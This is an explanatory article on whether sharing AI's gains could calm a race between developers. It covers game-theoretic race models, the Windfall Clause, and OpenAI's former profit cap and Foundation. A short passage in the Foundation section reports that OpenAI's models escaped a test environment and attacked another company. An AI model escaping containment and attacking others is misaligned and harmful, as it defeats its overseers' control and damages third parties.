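# Sharing the benefits of AI as a means to safety as well as fairness

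## What benefit sharing is and how it could affect safety

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means deliberately widening access to the technology's gains, whether the money it earns, the use of AI systems or the resources needed to build them. The few companies and state projects that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, work mainly in the United States and China, and much of the gain may stay there. The United Nations, governments and the companies themselves have called for sharing, many on grounds of fairness. Some add that sharing would make AI development less dangerous, because a company or country that expects a share of the gains no matter who wins has less reason to rush. Critics reply that disputes over shares delay agreements, and that some kinds of sharing give more people access to dangerous tools.

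### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the proposals by what is shared. The first group covers the resources used to develop AI: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For example, governments could fund a common pool of compute, much as a group of states jointly funded particle physics at CERN. The second group covers access to finished systems. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to a fifth or more of average yearly income in low-income countries. A company could charge less there. The third group covers money earned from AI. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would bind themselves in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits.

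Cash is the most flexible benefit on the list because recipients can also spend it on things unrelated to AI. Access to a model spares them the expense of building one, but the provider usually keeps control of it. Development resources offer the most independence, but only if recipients get them together, since chips are of little use to a country without engineers to run them.

Markets might do much of this unaided, so a sharing scheme could end up paying for something that was about to happen anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded freely available models hundreds of millions of times and that the price of using the leading models was falling fast. But moderate use of one leading model through its developer's paid service cost about $18 a month in early 2025, equal to 9 percent of monthly output per person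 in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population also had no reliable internet connection, which cheaper models would not fix.

Another gap in the market matters more for safety. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept their main chatbots out of China and Russia, so the market was not reaching the rivals whose behaviour worries people most. Deliberate sharing could include a promise of a share in the next decade's profits and a condition that recipients accept safety rules in return, neither of which comes with ordinary sales.

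### Why a race wears away caution

In this debate, a race is a contest to build or deploy advanced AI first, in which taking more care means going slower. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how such a race can leave every company worse off by its own standards. A company certain of finishing first would test its system as thoroughly as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to. When it has rivals, every week of testing puts its place at risk. If one company cuts its precautions to move ahead, the others cut theirs to catch up. The companies finish in much the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems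 than they wanted. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would do better if they all kept their precautions, but each expects to gain by cutting its own.

A hypothetical example shows how competition can lead developers to take risks that leave them both worse off. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If one cuts corners on safety, it creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, but its chance of winning if there is no disaster rises to 60 percent. It can now expect 57, while its careful rival can expect only 38. The rival does better by cutting corners too, even if that raises the risk of disaster to 10 percent. Each can then expect 45, less than the 50 they could expect if both took care.

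Real industries often avoid a race to the bottom. Drug companies also profit from being first, but Askell and colleagues think they most likely avoid such a race because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for their makers. They also concede that the advantage of moving first may turn out to be weak in AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes these payoffs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) In its table, two agents that both hold back get 5 each; if only one races, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent that trusts the other to hold back has no reason to race. The figures are a judgement about how dangerous racing is, and a reader may doubt them. If they are right, sharing would mostly need to reassure each government that its rival will hold back too, and compensation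 would matter less, because each government already prefers restraint.

Evidence on how people behave in such contests is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them a step and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were associated with a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round and, on weaker evidence, with being behind. These patterns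 come from exploratory analysis and need further testing, but they fit the idea that fear of losing causes much of the harm.

### Fairness, safety and power

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They open with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. They base the claim on five grounds: human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. This is the justice rationale, on which people have a claim to a share whether or not sharing reduces any risk. The safety rationale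 is that sharing makes a catastrophe less likely.

Justice and safety often support the same policy, but they differ on who should receive the benefits. Several of the arguments from justice are strongest for the poorest people, wherever they live. The safety argument applies to recipients able to do damage, such as a competitor close behind in the AI race or a state whose refusal would make an agreement fail. Ethiopia therefore has a stronger claim than China on grounds of justice, but far less effect on the race.

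The fairness and safety aims also conflict over whether sharing should have conditions. Conditional sharing gives benefits only to those who accept and keep specified commitments, for example on testing models before release, while unconditional sharing requires nothing in return. Making people sign a safety agreement before they receive what is theirs by right is hard to reconcile with fairness, but benefits that arrive regardless are a weak way to secure cooperation on safety.

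Benefit sharing in the narrow sense leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly where it was, while power sharing changes it, for instance by granting another state a veto over when the giver deploys its strongest models. Most cash transfers are benefit sharing, though a big enough payment that the giver cannot reclaim also shifts power. Monitored access, in which people use a model through a service whose provider can watch, limit and withdraw that use, is benefit sharing too. Releasing the trained parameters of a top model, known as open weights, is power sharing on a large scale, because anyone can then run or alter the model and the developer can never take it back. The distinction helps in judging what a given offer could achieve, since a government might adopt common testing rules in return for money but want a good deal more before it closed its own advanced AI programme.

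Either kind of deal usually asks the receiver to act now in return for a promise of something later. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would seriously harm whoever made it. Money already lodged with a neutral third party makes a promise credible in a way that a speech at a summit doesn't. The record on foreign aid gives potential recipients grounds for doubt. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income, but by the count in Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. AI adds another difficulty, because the winner of a race might become so strong that nobody could punish it for keeping everything. Monitored access has a smaller version of the same problem, since the provider can offer it safely only by keeping the ability to switch it off, which makes it risky for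 the receiver to depend on.

### Four claims about cause and effect

The debate over whether sharing the benefits of AI would improve safety rests on four causal claims, two for and two against. Each can be tested against history and current policy.

*Sharing makes losing a race less bad for the loser.* Suppose the winner of the invented contest described earlier must give 40 of its 100 to the loser. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival can now expect 49.4, slightly less than the 50 it expects from taking care. If the winner gives only 35, cutting corners is still slightly better for the developer. So the share has to be large, the competitors have to believe the winner will hand it over before they decide how fast to go, and they have to care about the prize more than about beating each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which introduced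 the model that much of this debate builds on, already listed sharing technologies among the ways to reduce the hostility that drives teams to take risks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how a smaller prize for winning might affect the risk of catastrophe. Three companies choose how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable. Half of the industry's final value goes to whichever company wins commercial leadership, and the rest is split equally among the three. Cutting the winner's half to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 49 percent. A rule that held all three to the same, much slower pace would lower it to 6 percent, so in the model a smaller prize is a poor substitute for an enforceable limit on speed. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan offers the calculation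 as an illustration, so it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

*Sharing gives countries a reason to join safety agreements.* A country can gain from others' caution while ignoring the common rules itself, and countries with young AI industries may fear that the rules will hold them back. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to membership and compliance, an exchange that states tried earlier with civilian nuclear technology. This works only if a country values the benefits more than the freedom it gives up and can't get them elsewhere. The point about markets matters most here, because no country will sign a treaty to get what it can download for free. The giver must also be able to detect a breach and stop the benefits. But calming a race depends on the loser receiving its share whatever happens, so a single scheme may struggle both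 to calm a race and to enforce safety rules.

*Bargaining over shares delays agreements.* Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must settle the terms of a deal before they can enforce it, and that the two stages can conflict. Governments that care a great deal about the future have more to lose by cheating, which makes a deal easier to enforce. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with them for a long time. With AI, they could hold out over whether to divide the benefits equally among states, divide them equally among people, or put the poorest countries first. Bargaining over shares causes a delay only if governments would have agreed on safety rules sooner without it. If poorer governments would have refused to sign without a share, the bargaining was necessary to reach an agreement.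 A delay does most harm if developers keep advancing AI during the negotiations.

*Sharing spreads dangerous capabilities.* Specialists call this proliferation, and it can happen in two ways that call for different safeguards. More people may gain the means to do harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. More developers may also reach the front of the AI race, where each newcomer adds to the pressure to skip testing. Dennis and colleagues note that some models of competition predict this second effect when a leader shares technology with a laggard, who might otherwise have stayed out of the race but now sees a chance of winning it. The claim holds against a particular scheme only if what is shared carries the dangerous capability or the means to build it, the recipient had no other ready source, and safeguards fail to contain it. Open weights for a model that could help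 design a pathogen would meet all three conditions, while a subsidised crop-disease app would meet none. Cash lies in between, since a government can spend it on clinics or on chips.

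## The Windfall Clause and a model of the race

Whether a promise to share profits would calm a race depends on how much the winner gives up and what its competitors think of the recipients. This question can be answered fairly precisely for the Windfall Clause, because one group of researchers has outlined its terms and another has added it to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

### What a company would promise

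O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set out this promise as a contract. They define a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would become outdated, since the AI that made one company rich might also make the whole economy much larger. They found no company in history that had reached 1 percent. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06 percent, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1 percent.

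The payment rises in brackets, like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues use illustrative rates and apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, when gross world product would be $268 trillion by one forecast.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
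| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would pay $488 billion and keep a little over 90 percent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a company worse off. The 1 percent rate raises little money and roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. The rate is meant to get a company used to paying, and to leave a record that would make it hard for the company to claim later that it never took the promise seriously.

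The money would go to a separate body, the distributor, which is the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should run it and whom it should pay. They would like it to spend money where it does the most good and to answer to the public, perhaps through elections for some of its managers. They also suggest giving the companies some influence over the spending, to make signing more attractive. That suggestion looks harmless in light of their main concerns, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, but it matters much more if the aim is to calm a race.

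### Why signing early costs little

A promise to pay a huge sum in an unlikely future is cheap today. If a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of owing that $488 billion in 40 years, the promise costs it about $70 million now, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. In return, from the day it signed, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about how AI's benefits are shared, and governments might be less inclined to seize or heavily tax its profits.

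The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend in court. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and shareholders might object to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should value the promise at its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, a year in which the company had been valued at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay from a company the size of Facebook in 2005, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

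Signing is a bargain only until a company can see a windfall coming. After that it costs real money, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project urgent. But if no company expects to pay, the clause gives them no reason to behave differently. It would start to affect decisions about safety only when the companies thought they might win, and by then the likely winner might regret having signed. We can use the race model to help work out whether it would.

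### How the race model works

Each team in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that its system would not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety matters because only the winner's system gets built.

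A disaster leaves every team with 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Enmity, e, is how bad a rival's victory is for a team, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) concentrates on the version in which all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader has an advantage of Δ over the runner-up and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected gain is then roughly s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e) × s, so it does better by overtaking whenever e × s is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without being overtaken, unless its lead is at least as large as e, in which case it can be perfectly safe and still win.

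With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.40, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.50 would lose the race, because the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.30 and would get only 0.25 from coming second. If enmity were 0.2, the leader could be perfectly safe with the same lead.

So races are most dangerous when they are close and when the competitors badly want each other to lose. A contract can't do much about how close a race is, but it might reduce the enmity if part of the winner's earnings goes to things the loser also cares about.

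### What a pledge does to safety

Bova and colleagues add two quantities. The first, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner must donate. The second, d, which they call donation enmity, is how bad the companies find the donations, on the same scale as e. When d is 0, a company values a donated dollar as highly as one it keeps, and when d is 1, it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gets some satisfaction from the donated part, for a total of 1 − τd. The loser gets the same satisfaction, which brings its position closer to the winner's, so the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If half the prize is pledged and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.72.

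The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to about 0.65. The prize is worth 0.9 to the leader instead of 1, but the leader has a 72 percent chance of enjoying it. Giving money away helps the leader because it makes the runner-up less desperate, which lets the leader slow down. The same formulas give the other rows of this table, all for a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Share pledged (τ) | Donation enmity (d) | Safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
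|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

When d is 0.8, the companies dislike the recipients almost as much as they dislike a disaster. Safety still rises slightly, to 0.48, but both companies are worse off than with no clause, so neither would sign. The choice of recipients is therefore part of the safety mechanism, and a dispute over it could make the agreement fail.

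The pledge in the 10 percent row is close to what a company earning $5 trillion would owe under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, and it barely changes the race. Their 50 percent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world product, so no company would give away half its total profits under their schedule. The safety argument therefore depends on a much larger pledge than the one they sketched.

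### Signing before or after a leader emerges

Companies might sign before anyone knows who is ahead. They would then have to allow for a dead heat, in which only a pledge of the entire windfall makes the winner fully safe. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often agree to pledge that much. In their typical case, two companies have enmity of 0.5, and each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Both gain from pledging everything as long as d is no higher than about 0.4.

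Companies are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. By the model's formulas, the average chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent with two companies and 45 percent with five, and the highest acceptable d rises from about 0.42 to 0.67. Five companies would therefore agree to give away the whole windfall even to causes they liked less than a rival's victory. The limit on d also rises when enmity is higher or capabilities are more alike. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to take this as a reason to make a race more dangerous, since the negotiations might then fail.

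If the companies sign late, when everyone's capability is known, they can limit their pledge to what is needed. In the example above, that is 65 percent, and the leader would agree to it for any d up to about 0.71. In general, a late clause can satisfy everyone whenever d is 0.5 or less and the race isn't already safe. Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is credible too. They argue that a company that learns where it stands may want to weaken its pledge but will rarely want to escape it altogether.

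That conclusion looks too hopeful. A leader far enough ahead to be safe without the clause gains nothing from it and still has to pay, as Bova and colleagues' own list of cases shows. Suppose d is 0.2 and the companies have pledged everything. The leader's payoff is 0.8, so it would prefer no clause if its safety without one would exceed 0.8, which happens when its lead is above 0.4. In the typical two-company race, the lead is that large 64 percent of the time. Self-interest would hold the leader to its promise in a close race, where the clause is most needed, but a court would have to enforce the promise in other races.

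### What the model takes for granted

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided as easily as money. But companies may also compete for control over the technology or the prestige of being first, which the clause would not share. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it would leave advanced AI in private hands. If money makes up only half of what the competitors want, pledging half the money covers a quarter of the prize, and safety in the example reaches about 0.51 instead of 0.72.

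The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. Bova and colleagues suggest that this could be true even of a disaster that is not existential, for instance if governments responded by banning the technology. But many accidents would mainly ruin the company responsible. If a disaster took away only the winner's prize and left the loser's payoff at 0.5, the runner-up would have less reason to take risks to get ahead, and the leader could maintain safety of 0.70 without the clause. Sharing therefore matters most for disasters that would harm even those who stay out of the race.

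Shrinking the prize for winning also solves only part of the problem. In Gan's model, each of three companies takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and would do so even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Without a contest for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would still be 12 percent, about twice what it would be under a common limit on speed. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest achieves only about 69 percent of what the common limit would.

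### Who decides where the money goes

Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the clause could make a race worse. Executives decide how fast a company moves, and ordinary corporate rules let them spend very little of its profits as they please. A founder who owns a tenth of a company might receive a tenth of the profits. Under a clause that takes half, the founder's share would fall to a twentieth, but the founder might also decide where the donated half goes. Someone with strong political views could well prefer that. The founder of a rival company, who may hold the opposite views, would then have even more reason to fear losing.

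The model supports this objection. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers feel the same about the donations. If instead the winner chooses the recipients and values the donations as highly as its own profits, while the loser finds them as bad as the winner's profits, the clause has no effect and safety stays at 0.40. If the loser finds them worse, with d at 0.8 for the loser alone, a pledge of half the prize lowers safety to about 0.31.

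One reader replied that in O'Keefe and colleagues' own sketches, the money goes to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no company, as far as Larks knew, had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. Larks also expected little from board oversight, because founders of technology companies often hold extra votes or fill the board with friends.

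Larks's remedy is to name the recipients in advance and make them the same for every company. One option is an equal cash payment to everyone in the world. Fixing the recipients would take the choice away from the winner, so competitors would no longer have to fear what a rival might do with the money. It would also rule out O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestion that companies could have some influence over the spending as a reward for signing.

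### Companies that don't sign

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that if only some competitors sign the clause, investors may prefer a company that hasn't, because it can offer them more of any windfall. The more responsible companies would then find it harder to raise money and might fall behind.

In the race model, a clause that only the leader signs would still make the race safer if investors stayed. If the leader pledged half its prize and d were 0.2, the runner-up would mind losing less, and safety would rise from 0.40 to 0.57. But if losing investors cut the leader's lead from 0.2 to below 0.14, the race would be more dangerous than before the leader signed.

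O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in shares instead of cash, and giving new investors a prior claim on the windfall. Paying in shares changes little by itself, since a company can sell new shares to cover a cash payment or use cash to buy shares back. Protecting new investors would reassure them but shrink the pledge. If the founders pledged half the profits on the original shares, then sold new shares until the originals made up a tenth of the company, the pledge would cover only 5 percent of the profits.

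Bova and colleagues have a better answer. They would write the clause as an assurance contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so investors would have no unsigned rival to turn to. However, any one company could block the agreement by refusing to sign, and a newcomer could enter the race later without having promised anything. A missing signature could matter a lot, because in the model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the most reckless competitor alone determines whether a given level of risk can last.

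Companies that sign might later try to avoid paying, but O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the obvious tricks. The contract could cover a company's subsidiaries, so moving profits among them wouldn't help. Selling the AI to a company outside the agreement wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit.

They are less sure what to do about a company so powerful that it could bribe judges or outwit any opposing lawyer. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court, but they concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which closely resembles the clause, offers some evidence of how well such promises last.

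### Other models of competition

Economists have since modelled the race without a Windfall Clause, but their models bear on how one might work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it is built. Once the market passes a critical size, the companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

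Dziuda explains this odd result in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. That reasoning depends on the value of winning, so a clause that reduced that value would presumably weaken it. In the model, another kind of binding promise could also help. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

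Gan's figures are less encouraging. When one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three slowed to that pace. If one company slows by less, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving company has anyway, but speed up when it is worth less. A clause that shrank the prize could therefore make one company's restraint less effective, even while it reduced the general pressure to race.

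The models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. More competitors increase the danger in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and in the one that Bova and colleagues use. In Polborn's earlier model, going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but each further competitor makes the group less reckless. This matters for sharing because a generous prize for losers could attract more teams. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) studies a winner-take-all contest in which only the most competitive teams take part. The Windfall Clause at least avoids paying teams to enter, since its money goes to outside causes that a company can value without competing.

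The Windfall Clause calculations treat the race as a single decision, whereas real companies can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed or pause at any moment. When neither is ahead, both can hold a pause without any payment, provided their technology is not too far beyond what current safety methods can handle. Past that point they race. They may also race when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Sharing is therefore not the only way to slow a race, though this kind of restraint is easier to sustain before the technology has moved far ahead of safety.

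### Evidence from a laboratory race

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han partly tests this theory. Its players competed for a prize of 100, and whoever was ahead at the end took all of it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that put language models through the same game, states in its rules that players shared the prize only if they tied.

If two players each make the same choice in every round and both choose Safe, each can expect 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival can expect 121.6 if no setback occurs and nothing if one does, so Safe play can last only if the risk of a setback is at least 51.5 percent. Unsafe play by both is also stable at any risk up to about 92 percent, because a lone Safe player would lose the prize. Either pattern could last at both of the risk levels in the experiment, which may help explain why players responded more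 to their rivals' choices than to the risk.

If the winner had to give the loser 30 of the 100, the same arithmetic shows that Safe play could last at any risk above about 36 percent. A player would still need to believe that the other would play Safe. Neither experiment varied how the prize was divided between winner and loser, so it is still unknown whether people would race less if the loser received more.

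## OpenAI's profit cap and other company pledges

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, limited what its investors could earn and promised the rest to a charity. It removed the limit in 2025. The Windfall Clause is still a proposal, so OpenAI's cap is the nearest thing to a trial of it.

### A limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By March 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a commercial subsidiary that outsiders could invest in. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the subsidiary. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested that summer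 outside the first round, so the 100-times cap may never have applied to it.

OpenAI left itself room to change the cap, saying in its announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". A later post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would grow more than sixfold in ten years.

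OpenAI wanted investors' money because it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned", and the cap helped it raise that money. It did not present the cap as a way to slow a race. But the same announcement said that, to avoid a race that squeezed out safety, OpenAI would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got nothing. Investors had to sign papers accepting that the company's charter came before their returns, which would have made such a merger easier.

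### What replaced the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. All its owners now hold ordinary shares with no profit cap, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

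Whether the public side gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received whatever remained after investors and employees took their maximum. The 2019 announcement gave no total for those maximum payments, so the table shows results for two assumed totals, $1 trillion and $3 trillion. The calculations treat the company's whole value as money to divide and leave out the warrant, which OpenAI describes only in outline.

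| Company value | Nonprofit's share under the cap, if others are owed $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share under the cap, if others are owed $3 trillion | Foundation's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $17 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The cap gives the nonprofit more than a 26 percent stake would once the company is worth about 1.35 times the total it owes the other holders. But if all the caps rose by 20 percent a year, a $1 trillion total would exceed $6 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would get nothing from a $5 trillion company. The warrant narrows the gap at the highest valuations in the table, but probably not by much. To match what the nonprofit would get under the cap from a $20 trillion company, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share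 from 26 percent to at least 85 percent.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and gave them up for 26 percent of the shares. A simple calculation partly supports him. If OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion, the cap is worth more to the nonprofit on average than the shares when the chance of the higher figure is above about 1 percent, whichever total the others are owed.

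The new arrangement does have the advantage of giving the charity money sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, made this his main argument for the change when he announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), and even Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of how OpenAI has kept its agreements, counts it as a benefit. Under the cap, the charity would have had nothing to spend unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which is an odd incentive for a body meant to restrain the company.

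Losing the cap on the largest profits matters most for a race, because the cap took the largest share of the prizes that companies would race hardest to win. A 26 percent stake does less to reduce the incentive to race. In the race model's earlier example, if the leader alone gave up 26 percent of the prize, its safety would rise only from 0.40 to about 0.47, assuming its rival thinks well of the recipients.

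### What the Foundation has paid out

The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). So the cap had left it with very little to give away. By the end of the year, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports, it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, and had made about $41 million in grants, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

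Spending has since picked up. In March, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and model testing. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is under 1 percent of a stake it puts at close to $200 billion, while American law would require a private foundation to spend 5 percent. This is partly because most of the wealth exists on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. To give much more away, the Foundation would have to sell or hand over OpenAI shares.

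The Foundation also appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had formally asked for delays twice. Those requests are the clearest sign in OpenAI's record of the structure slowing anything, and they came from a control right rather than a share of the profits. But this control has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led up to the attack.

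Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so Larks's objection to the Windfall Clause applies here too. A competitor who distrusts the people running OpenAI has little reason to feel reassured when many of the same people will decide how its charity spends its money.

### What others have promised

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets out OpenAI's plan to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and a share in the prosperity AI creates, but commits no specific sums. Altman and Pachocki also defend the plan on safety grounds, arguing that a world in which many people hold power will cope better with dangerous AI. They concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", and to address racing they propose an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, rather than relying on shared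 benefits.

GMA Network reports that Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. A government would have to impose those taxes. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which he presented as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth. More than 1,000 people, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity, promising to put a meaningful part of anything they earn from AI towards a universal basic income. The pledge's stated reasons are justice and social stability.

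| Pledge | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Binding contracts, replaced in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Property of a charity under state supervision |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion for disease research and AI resilience | Statement of intent with no published deadline |
| OpenAI's plan for broad benefit | Statement of intent |
| Anthropic's digital dividend | Policy proposal that needs a law |
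| Anthropic co-founders' 80 percent | Personal pledge |
| The AI Pledge for Humanity | Personal pledge with no fixed amount |

None of the companies argued that its promise would let a rival slow down and still share in the winner's gains. No evidence shows that any of the promises made a rival slow down, and such evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can observe how fast Google or Anthropic would have moved if OpenAI had never had a cap. Competition may instead have influenced OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's stated reasons for its new structure include raising capital and keeping talented staff, the same pressures O'Keefe and colleagues expected any company to face if it signed a Windfall Clause and its competitors had not.

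### Who could enforce a pledge

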